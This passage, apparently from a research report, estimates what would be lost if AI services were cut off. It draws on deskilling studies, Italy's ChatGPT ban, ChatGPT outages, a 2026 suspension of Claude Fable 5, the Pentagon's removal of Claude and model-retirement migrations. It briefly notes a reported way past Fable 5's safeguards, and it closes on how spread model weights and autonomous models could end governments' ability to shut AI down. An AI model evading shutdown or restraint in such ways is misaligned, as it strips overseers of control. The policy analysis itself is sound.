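Conclusions about whole organisations are even harder to draw from these studies. An organisation can give work to whoever still does it well, so it may lose less than its average employee does. It may also lose much more if an essential step depends on a skill that nobody has kept. The KAIST participants felt at a disadvantage because everyone around them still had AI. If a whole company lost AI, its managers might relax deadlines, but its best problem-solvers would have many more people asking for help.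 Outages and bans are better evidence about organisations because they cut off many people at once.

### Hidden dependence in supply chains

In November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Many people who used ChatGPT at work had probably never heard of Cloudflare.

A company can depend on AI without knowing it. It might ban AI from its own offices but send its payroll to a firm that can no longer check payslips without AI. That firm might not know either, if the AI is inside software it buys from someone else. Little is known about how common this is, and surveys of businesses' AI use will tend to miss it.

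Small risks add up along a supply chain. Suppose a manufacturer needs parts from ten suppliers, and each has a 10% chance of depending on AI so heavily that it would stop deliveries if AI systems were turned off. If those chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one supplier would stop delivering.

Hidden dependence can also make a fallback useless. A publisher that translates books with AI might keep a human translation agency in reserve, then discover during a shutdown that the agency's translators had been correcting the output of the same AI model. In the earlier model of shutdown costs, the publisher would have thought s was low when it was high.

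### Whether people can relearn

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is in principle the simplest kind of skill loss to repair, because people can start practising again. People who never had the skill must learn it from the beginning, and the time this takes varies enormously.

People learn simple skills quickly, but colonoscopy takes much longer to learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), participants put objects in order by following logical clues. The study took about an hour, and those who never used AI almost doubled the number of objects they placed correctly per minute. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that colonoscopy trainees need about 325 examinations of men, or 539 of women, to detect adenomas adequately. The less experienced doctors in their trial took well over a year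 to do about 190 each.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to describe both forgetting and relearning with an equation for the rate at which skill changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. The first term represents learning at speed α. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. The second term represents forgetting at speed β, and people forget faster when they delegate more.

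The equation implies that people who delegate everything lose half their skill every 0.69/β. On Park and colleagues' estimates, that is about 8 months for colonoscopy, 6 years for finding one's way without satellite navigation, and 29 years for the skills pilots need to monitor a flight. These figures are rough, because the first relies on the disputed Polish study and the last treats a 38% failure rate among pilots in a test as a 38% loss of skill. Still, some skills plausibly fade many times faster than others.

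The equation also implies that relearning is slowest at the start. After people stop using AI, they take about twice as long to get from no skill to half of full skill as from half to nine tenths. Park and colleagues conclude that complete dependence is almost irreversible. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for a single company or profession, since most experts learned their jobs from scratch within a few years. But they had teachers, so relearning would be much harder if the skill had disappeared everywhere, or if a shutdown left experts too busy to teach.

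### Capability or time

A system's capability mainly affects how much work people hand over to it, and the longer they rely on it, the more they forget how to do that work. After ten years of using software that was not AI, the accountants had forgotten parts of their job. A highly capable AI introduced last week would not have had time to erode anyone's skills, but it might already have let a company take on more work than its staff could handle alone.

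Better AI can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which recruiters assessing CVs with a high-quality AI were less careful and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Lower prices may also lead people to use AI more. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the AI was always right, but some participants paid less for each hint than others. Those with cheaper hints asked for twice as many on average, although the difference was only weakly significant. When they later worked without AI, they were as accurate as people who had never had it, but took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92.

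Park and colleagues argue that AI capability has a tipping point beyond which people lose their skills. In their simulations, people keep most of their skill while AI is less than 80% as good as a human expert, but lose most of it once AI reaches 90%. They estimate that GPT-4.1 had already reached 96% by April 2025, averaged over four tests. Human skills haven't collapsed since, but this doesn't refute the simulations, because they describe where skills eventually settle. Test scores also overstate how much of a real job AI can take over.

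If faster AI progress leads employers to hand over a job a year earlier, their staff also start to forget how to do it a year earlier. How much this matters in an emergency depends on the skill. By Park and colleagues' figures, doctors who completely delegated colonoscopies would retain 35% of their skill after one year and 12% after two, while pilots who completely delegated flight monitoring would retain 98% after one year and 95% after two.

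## What was lost when AI services were suddenly cut off

Several times since 2023, a regulator, a government or a technical fault has cut large numbers of people off from an AI service without warning. Researchers can use these events as natural experiments because the users didn't choose to lose the service, so a change in their work probably comes from the loss itself. To allow for holidays and anything else that affects everyone, researchers usually subtract the change in work among similar people who kept the service from the change among those who lost it, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

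The losses measured so far are mostly small. But people had used the services for months at most, in one case for three days, and nearly always had an alternative.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI discovered a fault that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories. Eleven days later, Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had broken privacy law, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy to ChatGPT, which was then four months old. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) notes that no press report had hinted at a ban, so Italians had no chance to prepare.

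*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

That figure refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On a typical day only about 2.4% of the developers made one, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Neither their total activity nor the amount of code they submitted changed significantly. So the ban didn't halve the work Italian programmers did, though it may have delayed some releases by a few days.

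A year later the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which dropped the 50% figure. They followed over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant change in overall output. But the chance that an Italian developer closed an "issue" (a reported bug or request for improvement) on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4%.

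Less experienced developers, meaning those who had joined GitHub since 2017, did slightly more without ChatGPT. In the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and other people's projects accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise. They cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also mention that ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

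Eight working days is a short time in software development, and a study of the whole ban found a different result. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, analysed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four afterwards. They matched Italian developers with similar ones in the other two countries and counted the projects each person started and the code changes they made or proposed to others. During the ban, this total fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the other countries, then returned to normal once ChatGPT was back.

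Beginners lost the most output. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, and it hadn't fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced developers showed no significant change. Italian developers also started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although that result was only weakly significant.

The two studies therefore disagree about whether beginners were better or worse off. They may disagree partly because Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did. Someone could be active on more days and still write less code. The studies also define beginners differently and use different comparison countries. The longer study is the better guide to a month without AI because it covers the whole ban, but the 6.4% loss is small enough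 that a different measure or comparison group might change it a lot.

These averages also include developers who had never used ChatGPT. If only 30% of Italian developers had been using it, for example, and the others carried on as before, an overall fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 21% among users. This is probably one reason natural experiments tend to find smaller effects than the trials that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, in which everyone in the test group had AI.

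Many Italians also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden increase in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Programmers could still pay for GitHub Copilot, an AI system that completes code. Bonabi and colleagues point out that Bard and Claude, which Kreitmeir and Raschky also list as alternatives, had not yet launched in Europe.

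Bonabi and colleagues looked for signs that these substitutes had reduced the losses. If developers had switched to Copilot, their losses should have been smaller in the programming languages it fully supported, but they were similar whether or not Copilot fully supported the language. The result was also much the same in the first week of the ban, when the researchers expected fewer people to have set up a VPN.

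### Share prices during the ban

Bertomeu and colleagues used the ban to estimate what ChatGPT was worth to companies. They matched each of 228 companies listed on the Italian stock market with a company elsewhere in Europe of similar size and profitability in the same industry. They then looked at information services and professional services such as consulting, the industries where ChatGPT could do most of the work. They left out finance because European banks were in turmoil that spring.

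Elsewhere in Europe, shares in these exposed industries did 4.7% better than other shares during the four weeks of the ban. In Italy they did about 4% worse. The difference, almost 9%, is the estimated effect of the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues got similar results when they measured exposure in other ways, such as how often managers mentioned AI to investors. Small and young companies lost more than large, established ones.

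A fall of 9% is too large to be explained by four weeks of lost work. A share's price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so if a company's shares cost 20 times its annual profit, losing a whole month's profit should reduce their price by only about 0.4%. Investors must have been worried about something longer lasting, or the gap had other causes. Exposed Italian shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues think might reflect doubts about future regulation.

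The Italian stock market as a whole didn't react significantly. Some companies may have gained, because the ban kept a useful tool from their smaller rivals.

The same study includes a more direct measure of lost work. Bertomeu and colleagues compared financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who forecast the profits of the same Italian companies, so news about a company couldn't explain any difference between the two groups. During the ban, the analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month, relative to those abroad. It isn't clear whether the analysts in Italy missed ChatGPT's help with the analysis or only with writing it up.

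### ChatGPT outages and share trading

An outage is much shorter than a ban and affects users everywhere at once. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied what happened on US stock exchanges when ChatGPT stopped working. They found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. The outages came on different days and at different times of day, so regular daily patterns in trading are unlikely to explain the results. The researchers also checked the news to make sure no other service had failed at the same time.

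Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10% during ChatGPT outages. The fall began about half an hour after ChatGPT went down, which suggests that investors weren't using it to place orders. They were probably using it to understand information, and traded less once they ran out of things they had already analysed. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, and for those with more professional investors who trade often.

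For comparison with the ChatGPT outages, Chong cites earlier research that found share trading fell by 3–7% on the first day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. The ChatGPT outages affected every user in the world, so the comparison doesn't show that investors needed ChatGPT more than electricity.

It would be surprising if a tenth of share trading depended on a chatbot less than a year old, and eight outages are a small sample. Even if the figure is right, much of that trading may only have moved to later in the day. The more worrying result is that share prices moved less during the outages, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer people were trading on good information. A market can function with less informed trading for two hours, but a longer interruption might leave share prices out of date.

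All this happened in 2023, when people mostly used ChatGPT by typing questions into it. Businesses now run agents that work unattended for hours, so an outage of the same length would interrupt much more work.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The most recent case involved a far more capable system, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes the launch as the first general release of a kind of model that Anthropic had initially considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic released a closely related model, Mythos 5, only to selected organisations. The two have the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards, particularly against use in hacking.

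Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The government had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and would draw similar abilities out of models the order didn't cover.

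Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that same evening, although the government's order didn't require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. As a result of the order, one of the world's most capable models became unavailable worldwide within hours.

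The shutdown drew plenty of criticism, but little of it was about lost work. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes people who thought that the government was punishing Anthropic, that Chinese-born researchers would go home, or that investors would lose confidence in American AI companies. But he was writing only a few hours after the shutdown, before most customers had started their next working day.

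In late June, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

### How much the suspension slowed programmers down

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to measure what programmers lost. Claude Code can add a line to a piece of work naming the model it used. Hua searched GitHub for these lines and found 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. She compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

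Hua's main measure was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that someone merged, or accepted, within seven days.

The developers switched models almost at once. Before the suspension, 82% of Fable 5 users' pull requests in the study named Fable 5. During it, fewer than 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8. On the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 had scored 69%, compared with 80% for Fable 5.

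This difference barely affected the developers' work. Their merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Their output didn't fall during the suspension either. Counting pull requests made with or without AI, they averaged 4.8 a day before Fable 5's launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended.

They were also slow to go back to Fable 5. In the two weeks after it returned, only 27% of their pull requests named it. That might mean they hadn't missed it much, but Anthropic had also limited how much subscribers could use it during the first week and had just released another model, and the two weeks included a US public holiday.

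Hua also looked at five occasions in 2026 when developers chose to switch to a newer Claude model. Where Anthropic had published both models' SWE-Bench Pro scores, the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher, but the estimated change in the merge rate across the five switches was −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). She thinks the main reason is that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do.

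The study's biggest weakness is that the merge rate had little room to rise. Fable 5 users were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged before the launch. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged their own code 95% of the time, usually within half an hour. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied with the work, but not that it was good or how long it took. If Opus 4.8 needed an extra hour of correction before the developer was satisfied, the merge rate would be the same.

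The data are also limited. Only about 7% of the pull requests that these developers opened during the suspension carried a line crediting Claude, so nobody knows which AI, if any, they used for the rest. Nobody in the study had Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch or during the suspension, yet the gap between the two groups' merge rates shifted by 2.6 points between those periods. That shift could be due to chance, but it is larger than the estimated effect of Fable 5. However, one version of the analysis, which covered all the developers' work and counted each developer equally, found a significant benefit of 3.6 points from Fable 5.

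Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a large loss. They fit the earlier example of the law firm that can always go back to last year's model, except that the developers went back to a two-week-old model.

The results don't extend to Mythos 5. An organisation that used it to search for security flaws might have found Opus 4.8 a poor replacement, because the Mythos models stood out most at hacking. The government returned Mythos to some users first, perhaps for this reason, or perhaps just because it trusted those users more.

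### Capability and the size of the loss

Removing Fable 5 seems to have done less harm than removing the ChatGPT of 2023, even though Fable 5 was far more capable. The studies measured different things, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the circumstances of each removal could plausibly explain the difference.

| What people lost | How long they had had it | How long it was gone | What they could still use |
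|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 months | 4 weeks | Copilot, or ChatGPT through a VPN |
| ChatGPT worldwide, 2023 | 2 to 9 months | 18 minutes to 4 hours | Search engines and a few rival chatbots |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 3 days | 19 days | Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models |

The Italian beginners had four months to get used to the only good chatbot available to them before they lost it. Fable 5's users lost a better model but kept a very good one, and three days was too little time to reorganise their work or lose any skills. The loss seems to have depended less on how capable the missing system was than on what alternatives remained and how long people had relied on it. If so, a more capable model becomes harder to withdraw only once people have built on it or its predecessors are no longer available.

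### Why a general shutdown could do more damage

If all AI were shut down, users couldn't go back to Opus 4.8. Hua compared two good models, so we can infer almost nothing from the result about the difference between having a good model and having none. METR's difficulty in recruiting developers to work without AI suggests that this difference can be large. Getting around the ban would also be harder. Italians could use VPNs to reach ChatGPT because it was still running in other countries, but a VPN can't reach a model that has been shut down everywhere.

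These interruptions were also short enough for people to postpone work, as participants in the KAIST study did. After six months, customers would have stopped waiting for the work.

Even the Italian beginners had learned to program largely without AI, so people who learn with it from the start may lose more than they did if it is cut off.

Difference-in-differences can miss damage that spreads to the comparison group. If an Italian software company had fallen behind and delayed its customers in France, the French developers' output would have fallen too. Because those developers were in the comparison group, the ban would have looked less harmful than it was. Connections between companies would matter much more in a general shutdown, because a company's suppliers and customers would lose AI on the same day.

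Finally, these studies measured public software projects, share trading and analysts' forecasts, none of which is a service that people need urgently. A hospital or a power company could have much more fallback than a software developer, or much less, and the studies don't show which.

### Why it could do less

These removals came without warning, and the first days without a tool are often the worst. The weekly figures from Italy are too imprecise to show whether people adapted to the ban. Output was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% lower in the second, 0.7% lower in the third and 7.4% lower in the fourth.

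People also had little reason to adapt. Italians widely expected ChatGPT to return, and Anthropic announced on the first night that it was working to restore access. Few managers would hire staff or redesign a process to cover an outage that might end within days. If they knew a shutdown would last for years, they would start making those changes at once, and the monthly loss would probably shrink.

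Italy's ban also left foreign rivals of Italian companies free to keep using ChatGPT, which a general shutdown wouldn't do. Within days, the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe, and the same fear may explain part of the fall in Italian share prices.

These considerations probably don't outweigh the lack of substitutes, at least in software, where AI now does so much of the work. They matter more for organisations that have time to prepare. A customer whose supplier announces a model's retirement months ahead can test a replacement while the old model is still running. Even the Pentagon, which in March 2026 ordered its contractors to stop using Claude in military work, had more than a single evening to find an alternative.

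## How long it takes to replace an AI system already in use

The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude and took just over seven. It could keep using Claude while it prepared other models, which greatly reduces the damage. Suppose an agency couldn't do 10% of its work without AI, lost the AI overnight, and restored the work steadily over seven months. It would lose about 3% of a year's output. If it could run the old system until the new one was ready, it might lose almost nothing.

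### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The military used Claude mainly to sift and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

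In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, saw it as a threat to the military's access to Claude. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, quotes him on the leadership's alarm at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

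Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes unrebutted evidence that the company could not access, alter or stop a model once it was running on military systems. The Pentagon itself would have to remove Claude.

### From the order to the last day of use

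On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Department of Defense and agencies like it six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

Civilian agencies acted within days. According to the court order, the Office of Personnel Management, the federal employment agency, blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude and told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, an organisation would do this before deciding to switch a system off. These cases show that removal can be very fast when managers will accept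 whatever follows, but there are no good measurements of what the agencies lost. On 26 March the court suspended the ban but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

The Pentagon moved much more slowly. On 6 March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that she would consider exemptions only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative". Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* reports that units had to give priority to nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence.

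Different parts of the military moved away from Anthropic's products at different times. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start replacing the products used in operations in Iran. Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

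The deadline also slipped. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's 180 days on 2 September. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Davies issued an almost identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force didn't issue its own order until 21 May. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

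On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The statement came 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline and six days after the last one.

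### What people had to rebuild

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Most of the work involved what people had built around Claude.

Maven contained prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that people had made with Claude Code. Air Force Times reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, and that military developers expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Any new model also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network.

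Users had to learn the new models' weaknesses. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers to check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that users would keep looking for Claude's usual mistakes and miss the different ones its replacement made. She expected the risk to be greatest early in the changeover.

Contractors first had to find out whether they used Claude, since it could be built into software they had bought. The Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to search their systems and report back, then another month to remove whatever they found.

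For most of the seven months, many people kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Elsewhere, one official said, staff who had previously asked Claude to search large datasets were doing it by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. They could still do that task without Claude, though the official considered the change wasteful.

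### Why it took seven months and not eighteen

In March, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. This was a reasonable guess, since Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before it got its top-secret clearance.

The Pentagon probably beat the forecast partly because the replacements already existed and their makers wanted the work. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. The department's leaders also badly wanted the change and could push approvals through faster than a contractor would expect.

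But the forecast and the result measure slightly different things. The Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude, and a unit could do that by abandoning a task or going back to Excel. Replacement is complete only when people can do the work acceptably again, which may have taken longer for some tasks.

Officials describe the change as painless. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Palantir's chief technology officer said that the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both have an interest in saying so, because Michael led the negotiations that broke down and Palantir's customers pay it partly for the ability to switch models. In March, before the replacements were in place, an IT contractor told Air Force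 Times that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

Another official told Vincent that someone could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the new models were worse than Claude.

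Seven months may also be longer than the job required. Some of that time went to drafting memos, and staff had reason to wait because the courts might have overturned the ban. The California court ruled against the government in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a risk.

Officials did not behave as if Claude were dangerous. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. Michael was still trying to agree a contract on 4 March. The court concluded that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism and did not genuinely fear sabotage. The Pentagon's pace in replacing Claude is therefore a poor guide to how fast it would move in an emergency.

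### The disagreement about Maven

The exact time it took to replace Claude in Maven, Claude's most important known use, is not public. On 10 September Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If so, Palantir rebuilt the system in perhaps four or five months.

However, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the last week of September for research, analysis and gathering intelligence, according to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a report on the BBC's story by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. They also said Claude was part of Maven. Lauren Kahn told the BBC that Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated into Maven.

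Both accounts could be true if the late use of Claude was in the 10% of classified work that Michael said had not yet moved, or if a few Maven users kept access after the main system had switched. If Claude was still doing much of Maven's work in late September, Michael was wrong. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and Michael had reason to make the change look easy, so it is hard to choose between the two accounts.

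### What software developers do when a model retires

When an AI company retires a model, developers whose software uses it have to switch to another. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved software away from models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search found 5,139 changes from 2024 to 2026 that seemed to match an official retirement, 3,933 of them for models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged that only 62% were real migrations, so Kim adjusted the main estimates for the errors.

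About 82% of the migrations came after the old model had shut down. The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the company announced it.

Although 82% of the migrations were late, only about a third of all migrations repaired a program whose model had already gone. Among the late migrations that the checkers confirmed, 40% repaired something that had failed, 45% looked like planned changes, and most of the rest only tidied up lists of models. Some programs weren't in active use, and others may have stopped using the old model before anyone cleaned up the code.

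A few programs failed without anyone noticing, because their error-handling code returned an ordinary-looking answer when the model was missing. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Developers given little notice usually migrated after the shutdown. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, and only 13% were late. Kim estimates that doubling the notice cut the odds of a late migration by about 60%. But longer notice didn't always mean fewer late migrations. OpenAI gave six months' notice for one early model, and 97% of migrations were still late. Developers also had to rewrite code to replace the Assistants API, which may have prompted them to plan ahead.

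Most migrations needed very little work, as the medians in this table show.

| How the software used the model | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending it prompts | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| As an agent or with other tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| With a search through stored documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| After training it further for a special purpose | 2% | 14 | 693 |

These figures include some changes that weren't real migrations. In the hand-checked sample, the median was 7 lines for software that only sent prompts and between 224 and 411 for the other kinds.

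Adding six lines takes minutes, so difficulty can't explain most of the delay. Developers either didn't know about the deadline or didn't get round to making the change. Experience helped only a little. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of the changes were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards, although changes for later retirements came sooner after the shutdown. Software that already had a layer for switching between models needed only a small change, but 70% of those changes were late.

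Where developers named the new model, only 8% had switched suppliers. Most chose a newer model from the same supplier, and 16% kept their supplier and added a second.

Kim could count only projects that somebody fixed. If a developer gave up when the model disappeared, there was no migration to find. The results are therefore better evidence of how people replace a model than of how many programs survive losing one.

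### Replacing one AI and removing all AI

The Pentagon and the developers on GitHub were all replacing one AI model with another. Six lines of code were often enough because the new model could do much the same work from much the same instructions. In a shutdown of all AI, there would be no other model to switch to.

The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. It therefore depends less on any one company, and could probably drop one of these suppliers faster than it dropped Claude. But it is no less dependent on AI, and if anything, its staff are using AI more. One official told Vincent that the team was ordered to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

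Sankar, the Palantir executive, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. In March a retired admiral, Mark Montgomery, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day in Iran and striking most of them. If Sankar's figures are right and the military lost all of these models, it would need 14 teams of 50 working in parallel, or 700 people, to plan 1,000 strikes every day.

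The US military has more than enough people to fill 14 teams, but it would have to find people who still knew the old method, or train new ones, and take them away from other work. Until it had done so, it would have to plan far fewer strikes. Seven months might be enough to train 700 planners, but the time it took to replace Claude is no evidence of that, because nobody was training people to do Claude's work.

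AI progress affects the two tasks differently. It made Claude easier to replace, because by 2026 several companies had models good enough to take over. If their models had been a year further behind, the Pentagon might have needed many more exemptions. But models may also become harder to replace as they grow more capable and people use them for more complicated work. Lauren Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot than an agent, and in Kim's data, agent software needed about ten times as many new lines of code as software that only sent prompts. Better rival models don't help in a shutdown that includes them. The replacement time then depends on how quickly people can relearn the work or get older software running again.

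## How copying and autonomy can end the ability to shut AI down

A government could lose the ability to shut down an AI system even if nobody depends on it, because copies of the weights may have spread to computers that officials can't find or reach. Having trained staff ready to take over the system's work wouldn't help officials shut down those copies, and slow adoption doesn't postpone this barrier.

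*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which argues that a global halt could be critical to reducing the risk of human extinction.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Governments keep the option to restrain AI, as Barnett defines it, if they would still have "the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" once they believed further frontier development was too risky.

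Under the restrictions he has in mind, countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, limit research that weakened the ban, and check that other countries were complying. People could keep using existing models, so this would be much less than a general shutdown.

The plan assumes that nobody has yet built a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett uses this term for any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to develop such a model, or be modified to do either. He lists fifteen ways governments might lose the option to shut AI down, in four groups, and rates how reversible each one is.

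| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | | |
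| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Barnett considers societal dependence on AI difficult to reverse, and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. This is plausible, since people can relearn a job, but once strangers have copied a model, nobody can retrieve every copy.

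However, the ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the "difficult" rating for dependence applies to a plan that lets people keep their existing AI. That rating may be too mild for a government that wanted to turn off all AI, because dependence would then be a much bigger obstacle.

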